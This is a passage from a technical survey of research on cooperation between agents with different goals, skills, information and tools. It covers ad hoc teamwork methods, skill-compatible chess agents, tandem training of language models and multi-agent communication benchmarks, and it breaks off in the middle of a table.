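An agent often won't know what its teammate wants. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies teammates who may want different things, such as apples or oranges. In its model, a goal is worth pursuing if the agent would benefit from it and either can reach it alone or has a teammate who wants it too. If a heavy orange takes two to collect, the agent can't get it with a teammate who doesn't want oranges or with one who can't pick them, so it can act sensibly without knowing which is the case. The difference would matter if the agent could persuade the teammate, but these games don't allow that.

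Their program, GRILL, first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recorded agents, then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. They tested it in two grid games with teammates who shared all, some or none of its goals. In the foraging game, more than 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile with all three kinds of teammate, and it scored well above the three methods they compared it with. It still worked alone too often when a willing teammate was available.

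In these games, each teammate displays a cue to its goals. One version of GRILL also learns to predict the teammate's actions. Learning to predict actions raised the average reward in the foraging game by only 5.5% when the cue was fairly clear, but by 95.2% when it was very noisy and 142.6% when there was none. Both agents always had the same skill level, so it is unclear how well GRILL would work with teammates that differed in both goals and abilities.

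### Practising with partners of different skill

An agent can also prepare for strangers by practising with many partners, without keeping an explicit list of types. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) do this with Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They train 32 agents separately in self-play and save three copies of each: one before any training, one when it earns half its final reward, and one at the end. They then train a new agent to play with all 96 copies, which no longer learn. Because the 32 agents train separately, they can develop different conventions. The earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners and require no extra training.

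These weaker partners were essential in Overcooked. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with and without the earlier copies in training.

| Test partner | With earlier copies | Fully trained copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and participants preferred it to agents trained with three other methods. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

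A half-trained agent is only a rough substitute for a less skilled person. It has the same actions as the fully trained agent, it can respond at every step, and its mistakes may not resemble a person's. Simmons and colleagues simulate reaction delays to account for the difference in speed.

Fictitious Co-Play also produces agents that always follow their partner's lead. The saved copies an agent trains with never adjust to it, so it has no reason to suggest a better convention. Sriraman and colleagues point out that such an agent adopts even a poor convention from a partner who could easily have switched.

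### Probing, then steering or deferring

Sriraman and colleagues propose ConventionPlay, a three-stage training method that adds practice partners that can switch between some conventions but not all. They compare the situation to that of a new chef, who can fit in with a kitchen's existing division of work or try to change it, depending on what the other cooks know how to do.

The first stage identifies the conventions. The program trains a population of agents in self-play and pairs each with every other. Their scores form a cross-play matrix X, where Xᵢⱼ is the score of agents i and j together. Agents that follow the same convention do well and badly with the same partners, so their rows look alike. The program can use spectral clustering to group agents with similar rows, or it can approximate the matrix as X ≈ ZWZᵀ, where Z records how strongly each agent belongs to each convention and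 the diagonal matrix W records each convention's value. In both cases the researchers specify the number of conventions.

The second stage creates adaptive partners. For each one, the program picks a random set of at least two conventions, but never all of them, and trains the partner to work with agents that follow any convention in the set.

In the third stage, the final agent trains with both fixed and adaptive partners without knowing which kind it has. It learns to test its partner by briefly following a more valuable convention. If the partner adapts, the agent steers the team toward that convention. Otherwise, it follows the partner's convention.

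The researchers used three test tasks. In a matrix game, two agents each choose one of eight actions for 20 rounds and score when their choices match. In a rendezvous game, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five methods, such as welding or riveting, and save time if one changes tools while the other works. Some test partners followed a fixed convention, while others were trained to adapt or given hand-written rules for adapting. In the matrix game, for example, a rule-based partner repeats its default action until it sees the agent play another action that the partner knows, and then copies that action from then on.

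The baselines were Fictitious Co-Play, three other ways of generating varied partners (MEP, LIPO and CoMeDi), and SyKLRBR, which trains agents in layers that each respond to the layers below. This table compares ConventionPlay (the version with clustering) with the best baseline in each test, for the case where every convention has a different value. The scores are percentages of each game's range. Even a perfect agent would score less than 100, because many partners don't know the best convention.

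| Task | Method | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Rule-based adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Best baseline | 37.4 | 48.1 | 15.9 |
| | ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Rendezvous | Best baseline | 56.5 | 53.7 | 27.9 |
| | ConventionPlay | 60.6 | 66.1 | 36.6 |
| Task-Relay | Best baseline | 44.3 | 14.5 | 24.8 |
| | ConventionPlay | 44.7 | 53.7 | 58.6 |

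The gain was largest in Task-Relay, where the other agents and their adaptive partners often waited for each other to commit to a method. With partners who can't switch, the researchers put the loss from probing at 0 to 5%, although it was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value (74.3, compared with 81.3 for the best baseline). In the matrix game, ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six rounds with a partner fixed on the worst convention, while most baselines adopted it within three. The gain was small with rule-based partners in the matrix game, where ConventionPlay achieved 51% of what was possible with each partner, compared with 49% for Fictitious Co-Play.

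The partners in these tests know different conventions but have the same available actions, so the results don't show whether an agent could discover that its partner lacks an action. The matrix approximation assumes that any two agents with the same convention are compatible, but this assumption can fail when partners must take different roles. No people took part in the tests, and a person who needed more than six rounds to notice and respond to a probe might look like a partner who can't switch.

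### Asking the teammates

If teammates can communicate, the simplest way to find out what they can do is to ask. When a new robot joins a team in the home-tidying system of Liu and colleagues, it broadcasts its capabilities and the other robots reply with theirs. The language model GPT-4 plans for the new robot by proposing three sub-tasks and ranking them. The robot announces the top one and waits for responses. If the sub-task is to explore a bedroom and a teammate replies that it has already done so, GPT-4 can reject the sub-task and consider the next.

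The researchers tested the system in 1,350 simulated tidying tasks with three to five original teammates. Teams that also used a language model put away every misplaced object in 21.1% of tasks without the newcomer, 25.0% when it joined at step 100, and 26.3% when it was present from the start. A newcomer that acted at random made no difference. Without the exchange about the newcomer's intended sub-task, its team succeeded in 23.6% of tasks, so communication accounted for about half the improvement. The success rates are low partly because the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

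Asking teammates what they can do removes much of the guesswork, but only if their answers are accurate. All the teammates in these tests were robots, which can look up their maximum load, but a person may misjudge their limits or be reluctant to admit them.

### Teammates who look less far ahead

Some abilities are hard to put into words. Few chess players, for example, could say exactly how many moves ahead they look. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses agents' moves to estimate how many steps ahead they search. The agents differ in this ability but have the same actions and information.

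An agent that searches deeply can simulate one that searches less deeply, and so infer its teammate's search depth. After each move by the teammate, it works out which moves would look best at each depth up to its own. It rules out any depth at which the observed move is not among the best, and divides the probability of each remaining depth by the number of moves tied for best at that depth. When the agents' estimates are noisy, it can lower the probability of depths at which the move looks poor instead of ruling them out.

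In one test game, two agents take turns moving a single figure. Coins worth 100 points each lie beyond a strip of fire that takes away 2 points per turn. Two experts that look 20 steps ahead cross the fire and score 1,490. Two novices that look two steps ahead never cross and score 0. When an expert is paired with a novice and doesn't allow for its limits, the expert keeps stepping into the fire and the novice keeps stepping back out, so they score −20. An expert that estimates its partner's search depth gives up after one attempt, and the team scores −2. In another game, two agents have to pass through a narrow tunnel. Two experts score 90 and two novices score 4. An expert and a novice score 4 if the expert recognises the novice's limits and gives way. Otherwise they block each other and score 0.

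Estimating the partner's ability therefore prevents most of the harm in these games, but the team still does no better than two novices. In a cooperative version of checkers, the benefit was small. Over 960 games between mixed teams, the teams whose expert estimated its partner's search depth had more wins than losses, with a difference equal to 3.3% of the games played.

Jin and colleagues don't guarantee that the estimate will settle on the true depth. For example, if the same move looks best at every depth, the agent learns nothing from it, just as the robot may learn nothing from watching a person walk past the box. The agent also can't simulate a deeper search than its own, so it plans as if a stronger teammate were its equal. If the teammate makes moves that no search up to the agent's own depth would choose, the agent can conclude that the teammate looks further ahead, but not how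 much further.

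## Does greater skill make an agent a better partner?

In the fire-crossing game described above, replacing one of two novices with an expert that ignores the other's limits makes the team worse. Chess is a harder test of the same problem, because the best programs play far better than any person, and people who copy a program's move often can't find the right continuation. Skill-compatibility is a strong agent's ability to act so that a much weaker partner can follow up well. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used chess to study whether this ability is separate from playing well.

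### Two team games

In both games, two teams of a strong "senior" and a weak "junior" play each other, and teammates share a colour. The standard senior is Leela, an open-source version of the chess program AlphaZero. The researchers limited how far it could search, but it still had an estimated rating of 3,050, well above any human player. The junior is Maia, a program that learned to predict the moves of people on the website Lichess. Most of the tests use a Maia that imitates players rated 1100, about the 20th percentile on the site. Maia chooses its moves without looking ahead.

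In Stochastic Tag Team, a coin flip before each move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it. The partners can't consult each other, unlike in mixed teams where a person asks an engine for advice. The senior therefore has to choose moves that lead to positions the junior can handle. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to the driver at any moment.

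The second game, hand and brain, is also popular with human players. The senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the hand and chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often picks an inferior move that suits his partner better.

### Three ways to build a compatible partner

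The first agent, Tree, is Maia with search added. It looks ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions, not a stronger engine's, so its plans reflect how the junior tends to play.

The second, Expector, uses models of the other players to find the choice with the best average result. In the coin-flip game, it considers five promising moves and simulates the next two turns after each, the first by the opponents and the second by its own team. A senior or a junior may play each turn, which makes four equally likely cases, and Expector picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that the hand might make with each type of piece. Suppose the best knight move would leave an 80% chance of winning, but the hand finds it only 30% of the time and otherwise plays a move that leaves 40%. Naming the knight then gives an average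 winning chance of 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. If all the likely bishop moves leave 60%, Expector names the bishop, while an engine that looks only for the best move names the knight.

The third agent, Attuned, is Leela after extra training on games between teams of Leela and Maia. The researchers generated 10,000 such games for each version of the agent. Attuned doesn't need to simulate its partner during play, because the training has adjusted its judgement to games where Maia makes some of the decisions.

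### The stronger engine loses

Hamade and colleagues then put each agent in charge of one team and Leela in charge of the other, with identical Maias as the juniors. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, so equal teams would each score 50%. The last column of the table shows how each agent did alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Senior | Coin-flip game (%) | Hand and brain (%) | Alone against Leela (%) |
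|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 or 4.5 |
| Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

(Attuned's two solo scores are for the versions trained on the coin-flip game and on hand and brain. Expector's is for the coin-flip version only, because the other version names pieces and can't play alone. Another table in the paper gives slightly different hand-and-brain scores, 55.0 for Expector and 56.0 for Attuned.)

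All three agents beat Leela's team in both games, although Leela easily beats each of them in ordinary chess. Tree almost never takes a point from Leela one-on-one, yet it has the best result in hand and brain.

The last row shows that a senior closer to Maia's level than Leela is not necessarily a better partner. With a second Maia as senior, the team scored only 7.5% in the coin-flip game. In hand and brain it scored 27.5%, below the 40% that Maia achieved when it chose its moves freely with no brain. A brain that is no better than the hand sometimes rules out the piece the hand would have moved, even though the brain has no better move in mind. Skill clearly matters, but beyond some level it matters less than how the senior uses it.

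The size of the players' mistakes helps explain why. The researchers measured how many percentage points each move took off the team's chance of winning. In the coin-flip games against Expector, Leela lost 1.16 points per move and its junior lost 4.21, so the junior accounted for almost four fifths of the team's lost points. Even a perfect senior could have saved only 1.16 points on its own moves. Expector lost 1.37 points per move, 0.21 more than Leela, but its junior lost only 3.37, which was 0.84 less than Leela's junior. The gap between the two juniors was widest in nearly won positions, where a weak player has the most to lose.

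### Traps and easy positions

A senior can create this gap by making things easier for its own junior or by setting traps for the other team's. To measure traps, the researchers compared the opposing junior's mistakes immediately after a senior's move with its mistakes after a move by that senior's junior. The opposing junior lost 1.38 points more after Expector's moves, 0.54 more after Tree's and 0.25 more after Attuned's. Leela's moves had no such effect.

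They measured help in a similar way, two turns later, when the senior's own partner might have to move. Expector reduced its partner's losses by 1.88 points if Leela had moved in between and by 0.61 if the opposing junior had. The figures for Leela as a senior were 0.12 and 0.30. Tree also helped its partner, though less than Expector did, and Attuned had no measurable advantage over Leela. Tree and Attuned influenced the game more slowly. Their junior played better than the opposing junior even when no senior had moved in the previous two turns, which suggests that the seniors' earlier choices had led to positions that suited their partner.

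Hamade and colleagues also built two restricted versions of Expector. One looks only at the opponents' next turn, so it can set traps but can't plan for its partner. It scored 62.5%. The other assumes that Leela will always make the opponents' next move, so it has no reason to set traps and can only help its partner. It scored 57.0%. Both beat Leela's team, but setting traps raised the score more than helping the partner did.

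Most teams outside chess have no weak opponent to trick, so for them 57.0% is a fairer indication of what compatibility is worth than 66.5%. The same caution applies to hand and brain. Expector was the only brain that improved its hand's moves, which were 0.3 points better than Maia's unrestricted choices. Tree won more often, but its hand's moves were 0.2 points worse than the hand's unrestricted choices. Much of Tree's advantage came from the other team's mistakes. When Tree made its hand switch to the move it wanted, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their reply, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela.

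### How well the agent must know its partner

In the main tests, the agents had unusually good information about their partners. Expector modeled its junior with the same Maia program that played as the junior, and Tree and Attuned were also built around that version of Maia.

The researchers tried several less familiar partners. When they replaced both juniors with a Maia that imitates players rated 1900, agents designed for the weaker Maia lost to Leela's team in three of six tests, scoring between 37.5% and 45.5%. Agents designed for the stronger Maia and tested with the weaker one won all six, scoring 51% to 57%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the agents designed for the weaker Maia played inferior moves to set traps that the stronger junior didn't fall for. Overestimating the junior was therefore safer than underestimating it in these games.

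They also used programs trained to imitate 23 individual Lichess players. Expector had only a general model of players at a similar level, and its median score fell to 53.3%, though its wins were still statistically significant with 18 of the 23. For two further players, replacing the general model with a model of the individual player raised Expector's score from 57% to 68% and from 53% to 66.5%.

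Knowing a partner's strength was not enough to play well with it. Expector and Attuned both scored 44% when paired with a different engine, Stockfish, weakened to about the level of the 1100-rated Maia. An Expector designed for this partner scored 55%. The weakened Stockfish makes different mistakes from Maia, so a senior that prepares for Maia's mistakes prepares for the wrong ones.

No people took part in any of these games, and a model of human play can wrongly predict what a person would do. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer model, Allie, which predicts human moves more accurately than earlier programs and also imitates how long people think and when they resign. But even an accurate model of past games doesn't cover how people adjust to an unusual partner.

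Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested hand and brain with people in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. They paired 21 club players, rated from 400 to 2200, with a 1500-rated Maia and let them choose before every turn whether to be the hand or the brain. The players usually kept their role, and their moves tended to be worse after a switch. Switching may not have caused the worse moves, since players may have switched because the position was difficult. The partner was an ordinary Maia, so the study leaves open whether people would do better with an agent like Expector than with Leela.

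### From chess moves to written reasoning

More recent work has applied the coin-flip idea to language models. The training that teaches these models to reason often rewards only a correct final answer, so it doesn't encourage reasoning that a weaker reader could continue.

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, paired two versions of the model Llama 2 on school maths problems. The senior specialised in these problems and solved 39% of them alone, while the junior solved 24%. A coin flip decided which model wrote each word, and the senior then learned from the joint solutions that reached the right answer. At first it used a special notation for calculations, unfamiliar to the junior, in 99% of its answers. After 20 training updates it had stopped using the notation and still solved 33% of the problems alone. When the senior trained on solutions it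 had written by itself, it kept the notation, but its accuracy fell from 40% to 34%. The loss of skill was therefore probably due more to the simple training method than to the weaker partner.

A follow-up, *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), supports this using a more modern training method, a newer model and competition maths. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before training. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct, first when the senior worked alone and then when the two models took turns after every reasoning step.

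| Training of the senior | Alone (%) | With the junior (%) | Share of solo score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3 |
| With the junior | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8 |
| Standard, with a strong penalty for departing from the junior's word choices | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0 |

In chess, the compatible agents were much weaker than Leela when they played alone. Here the senior became a better partner with no clear loss of solo skill, and letting it solve problems with the junior worked better than forcing it to write like the junior. But the benefit was only about two percentage points, and the senior could not have had a more familiar partner. The chess results with Stockfish suggest that compatibility with one junior may not carry over to another that works differently. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, as Maia does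 in chess, but no such model exists yet for general reasoning.

Without such training, a more accurate model is not reliably easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the first part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and let them finish the problem. Of the 12 stronger models compared, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh by how much its reasoning helped the small models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Overall, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39).

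A strong partner must also cope with what the weaker one contributes. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave 15 models problems they could solve, then interrupted them partway through by inserting the start of their reasoning about a different question. AM-Thinking-32B, the model with the best maths results, recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model with far lower maths results, recovered 98.4% of the time.

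A team's performance can also depend on who begins. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two models different halves of a maze and had them agree on a route. Most of the 32 models they tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went first, it explained how it would describe positions in the maze, but when it went second, it partly copied the weaker model's less precise style.

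The stronger side can instead adapt its instructions. *Skill Transfer* (2026) starts from written procedures that work well for a strong agent but fail for a weak one, because they leave out steps the strong agent takes without being told. The method compares how the two agents carry out a procedure and adds the missing steps, which substantially narrows the gap between them without retraining.

### Advice that changes later choices

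All of these partners were programs. Evidence from people comes from a slot-machine experiment by Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They recruited 52 people online to play a game with six arms, each paying between 0 and 4 points per pull. Neither the player nor the AI adviser knew the odds. On each of 30 turns, the player named an arm, saw the adviser's suggestion and then made a final choice. Everyone played once without help and once with each of four advisers:

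- UCB, the method described above that adds a bonus for rarely tried arms. It picks the arm with the highest value of x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the arm's average payoff so far, nᵢ the number of times the team has pulled it and n the number of the current pull.
- Horizon-aware UCB, which multiplies the bonus by a factor that shrinks from 1 to 0 over the game, so that it explores less as the end approaches.
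- 0.1-Greedy, which picks the best arm so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
- 0.9-Greedy, which picks at random 90% of the time.

The researchers measured regret, the number of points a player loses by not always pulling the best arm. In simulations without a human partner, horizon-aware UCB had an average regret of 22, UCB 23, 0.1-Greedy 36 and 0.9-Greedy 40. People playing alone averaged 23.

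Horizon-aware UCB performed best alone and also made the best team. People working with it did better than either did alone, which is complementarity. The other teams' results did not follow the advisers' solo scores. UCB alone was only 1 point worse than horizon-aware UCB, but teams with UCB were 6 points worse than teams with horizon-aware UCB, and worse than people without an adviser. Teams with 0.1-Greedy did 2 points better than teams with UCB, which could be chance, although 0.1-Greedy alone was 13 points worse than UCB alone. Participants' ratings of the advisers broadly matched the advisers' solo performance.

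Participants immediately switched to the suggested arm only about once in 30 turns, but the advice also affected what they tried later. They took an average of 5.4 pulls to try an arm that horizon-aware UCB would have suggested when they had no help, and fewer than 2 when its advice was on screen. For 0.1-Greedy, the delay was about 2.5 pulls with or without advice, so its suggestions added little to what people would have done anyway. A designer who assumes that people either follow a suggestion at once or ignore it would miss most of this influence.

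Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people do best with an adviser whose strategy resembles their own. They sorted participants into 21 who explored first and then settled on one or two arms, as horizon-aware UCB does, and 31 who kept exploring throughout, more like 0.1-Greedy. In the first group, 57% scored best with horizon-aware UCB. In the second, 39% scored best with 0.1-Greedy and 16% with horizon-aware UCB. This evidence is weak because the researchers sorted the participants by hand and the second group's average regret was about the same with both advisers.

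### What a high team score can hide

In the slot-machine game, the person makes every final choice. When both partners can act, a good score may just mean that one of them did most of the work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of how much partners build on each other's actions and applies it to Overcooked.

The measure describes each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take the action. Two actions by different partners are interdependent if an effect of the first is a precondition of the second. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This counts as constructive interdependence if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the partners don't just pass it back and forth.

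The researchers tested four agents, including one trained with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, described above, the cooks depend on each other. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make a soup alone, but passing onions across the middle counter is quicker than carrying them around it. In a first test in Counter Circuit, a scripted partner kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to use. The agents ignored 76% to 100% of them. Two agents, including the FCP agent, delivered no soups, although they could have cooked one by themselves.

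Biswas and colleagues then ran a study with 31 people, after a pilot with five. This table shows the average score, the number of constructive interdependencies and the share of the person's potential handovers that the agent ignored.

| Agent | Kitchen | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Handovers ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70 |
| | Forced Coordination | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38 |
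| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82 |
| | Forced Coordination | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40 |
| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81 |
| | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41 |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98 |
| | Forced Coordination | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37 |

Teams with more constructive interdependence also scored higher when the partners needed each other (r = 0.81), but the two were almost unrelated when they didn't (r = 0.19). Scores also didn't reliably reflect interdependence when agents played with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, which by itself would suggest they were equally good partners, but COLE's copies built on each other's actions about ten times per game and HSP's about twice.

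The agents missed most of the chances to use their partner's work. The measure may overcount ignored handovers, because it treats every onion on the counter as an offer, and people sometimes put one down for another reason. Low interdependence isn't always a fault, since two cooks who each make their own soup may be doing fine, but in this kitchen using the partner's work would have saved time.

One likely cause is that agents seldom find cooperative strategies during training if they can earn the reward alone. Biswas and colleagues therefore added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the reward of three of the agents. Over 5 million training steps, these agents increasingly built on their partners' actions, while their task scores stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. The comparison covers only training, so it doesn't show that the new agents would pick up more of the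 onions a person leaves for them.

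## How do partners coordinate when they see different things and hold different tools?

The two cooks in the video game Overcooked both see the kitchen, so one can leave an onion on the counter for the other without saying anything. When partners see different things or have different tools, they usually have to communicate. Each must work out what the other knows, what it needs and what it can do with new information. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) points out that if one partner conveys its private information inaccurately or unclearly, the others may be unable to act on it.

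### What a message has to contain

Even an accurate message can be useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. If each reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both answer 50% whatever they have seen, and neither learns anything from the other. Naming the connectors would tell them immediately whether the two match.

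The reports lose I(Y; U | S, P) bits, which is the information that the agents' private evidence U provides about the outcome Y beyond the shared evidence S and the exact reports P. Here the loss is one bit, which is the whole answer. In a harder version with several product specifications, pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a language model that received the specifications themselves was right in all 60.

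A probability can be more useful than a recommendation alone because it shows how strongly the evidence points one way. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with three clues split between two partners. If the partners tell each other only which action they prefer, they miss the best choice a quarter of the time. Exchanging exact probabilities lets them combine all three clues.

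The sender also has to choose which facts to send. Suppose one partner knows an error code and the other holds a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries. If the manual holder has to speak first, it needs about 64 bits to be sure of including the right entry. If its partner states the code first, 6 bits for the code and 1 for the answer are enough. Chu and Shen tested this with two sizes of the language model Qwen, limiting the messages to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). Both models answered all 100 questions when the code came first, but only 74 when the manual holder had to send as many entries as would fit. Writing the manual more compactly removed this difference.

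Finally, the recipient has to use the message correctly. When the larger Qwen model received a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact form, it answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason. Another model, Gemma, made a more basic mistake. In 32 of 50 exchanges, the agent that knew the error code never shared it with its partner.

### Common ground and repair

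People deal with these problems by building common ground, the beliefs and goals that partners share and know that they share. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) draws on a theory by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who call this process grounding. One partner presents something, such as "place the red piece at the top". The other shows that they have understood, perhaps by saying "done", or asks which red piece. If they ask, the speaker repairs the misunderstanding by adding that it is the one with three stripes.

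The partners keep communicating until they understand each other well enough for their purpose. They also try to keep their joint effort low, so a rough description followed by a quick correction is often better than a perfect one. In earlier experiments, pairs who repeatedly discussed the same objects settled on short names for them and needed fewer words and corrections over time.

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether this also happens between people and an AI model. Forty participants each solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. The helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to recreate it from 24 similar-looking pieces. Half of the participants were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that reused the same pieces.

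Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the worker's progress, but they didn't become more accurate from one puzzle to the next, with or without the pictures. In earlier research, human pairs asked and explained more to make up for having no shared view. The pairs with GPT-4.1 asked for clarification and corrected each other less.

One reason may be that GPT-4.1 often failed to clarify or to retain corrections. When one worker asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece. In another session, the person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People adapted more readily. When the model mentioned the ID numbers its software used for the pieces, some participants started using them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0".

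*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human pairs with pairs that included GPT-5.2. In each of four rounds, a director described the same 12 baskets in a certain order, and a matcher picked them out of 16. When both partners were people, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points per round. It fell by 5.3 points per round when GPT-5.2 played both roles and by 15.3 when GPT-5.2 directed a person. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

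When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the descriptions became shorter over time, as they did between people. But they reused fewer words from the previous round, which may have left the person unsure which basket the model meant. The researchers had turned off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies quick, so the results may understate what it can do.

Zeng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which people and AI models took turns describing abstract shapes. Pairs of people improved with practice, and so did pairs of AI models, but mixed pairs did poorly. Partners may therefore struggle to build common ground partly because they are mismatched, and not only because either one generally lacks the ability.

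### Four ways to divide a task

In both experiments, one partner has the information and the other has the puzzle pieces. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) compares four ways of dividing a task. Two copies of GPT-4o look at pictures of the puzzle and exchange text messages for up to 30 turns. The researchers ran 100 conversations per task, then another 50 per task with added instructions on how to collaborate.

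| Task | What the partners see and can do | Success (%) | With added instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | One sees a sequence of four abstract shapes; the other has to reproduce it without seeing it | 34 | 46 |
| Map Task | One sees a map with obstacles; the other moves without seeing the map | 55 | 68 |
| Grid Coordination | Both see the same grid; one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73 | 80 |
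| Scene Comparison | Each sees a version of a scene with two objects missing; both can report differences | 80 | 88 |
| All tasks | | 60.5 | 70.5 |

In Grid Coordination, the partners differ only in their tools, much like the split spacecraft controls described earlier, while in Scene Comparison they differ only in what they see. Tangram Reference and the Map Task combine both differences and had the lowest success rates. But they are also harder in other ways. Tangram Reference uses abstract shapes that are difficult to describe, and a successful Map Task typically took 19 turns, compared with four for Grid Coordination.

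To find out what went wrong, Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in all 400 original conversations. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 1,621 errors into six types:

- Verification (34.7%): the agents declare success too early or lose track of the current state of the task.
- Feedback integration (21.2%): they ignore feedback, for example by repeating an answer that the game has rejected.
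- Grounding (17.4%): their messages are vague, wordy or repetitive.
- Progress tracking (15.1%): they forget what they have already tried.
- Spatial reasoning (6.0%): they misjudge the layout, for example by sending a partner into a visible obstacle.
- Visual interpretation (5.6%): they misread the picture.

Failures to use feedback were more harmful than verification errors, which were the most common kind. Verification errors occurred in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of unsuccessful ones, perhaps because successful pairs checked their work more often. Failures to use feedback occurred in 21.5% of successful conversations and 78.5% of unsuccessful ones. In one Tangram game, the agents learned that two of their four shapes were wrong, tried another sequence, and then resubmitted the first, a mistake that an agent working alone could easily make too.

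The added instructions addressed all six types of error. For example, they told the agents to treat their first interpretation as a guess, never to resubmit a rejected answer and to confirm that they understood each other. Success rose in every task. The overall gain of 10 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the gain in any single task could be. The study also doesn't show which instructions helped.

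GPT-4o is an old model, so these success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. Hernandez and Wilson give human success rates of about 70% to 96%, but these are only a rough comparison because they come from related experiments with different formats and participants. The study also did not test GPT-4o working alone with all the information and tools, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from dividing the task.

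### The same mazes, alone and in pairs

The maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, compare models working alone with models working in pairs. The researchers make two copies of a six-by-six maze and hide about half of the squares on each, so that the two copies together show everything. Each model first solves mazes alone with a complete map, then alone with both partial maps, and finally with a copy of itself, with one partial map each. If the shortest route has a steps and the pair ends up b steps from the goal, the pair scores (a − b)/a.

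Half of the 32 models solved the mazes almost perfectly with the complete map. About a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two partial maps themselves, which is a weakness in individual skill. Almost all did worse still when a partner held one of the two maps, although the pair had the same information. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, could solve mazes alone, but two copies of it reached the goal in only 1% of games. Two copies of GPT-5 succeeded in 97%, so the loss is avoidable.

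In one failed game, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row, then column, but its partner read them as column, then row. The agents didn't notice the mistake immediately because the start and goal had the same coordinates either way.

Davidson and colleagues also paired models of different strength. This table shows the average score of five such pairs, split by which model wrote the first message, and each model's score when paired with a copy of itself.

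| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger starts | Weaker starts | Two copies of the stronger | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
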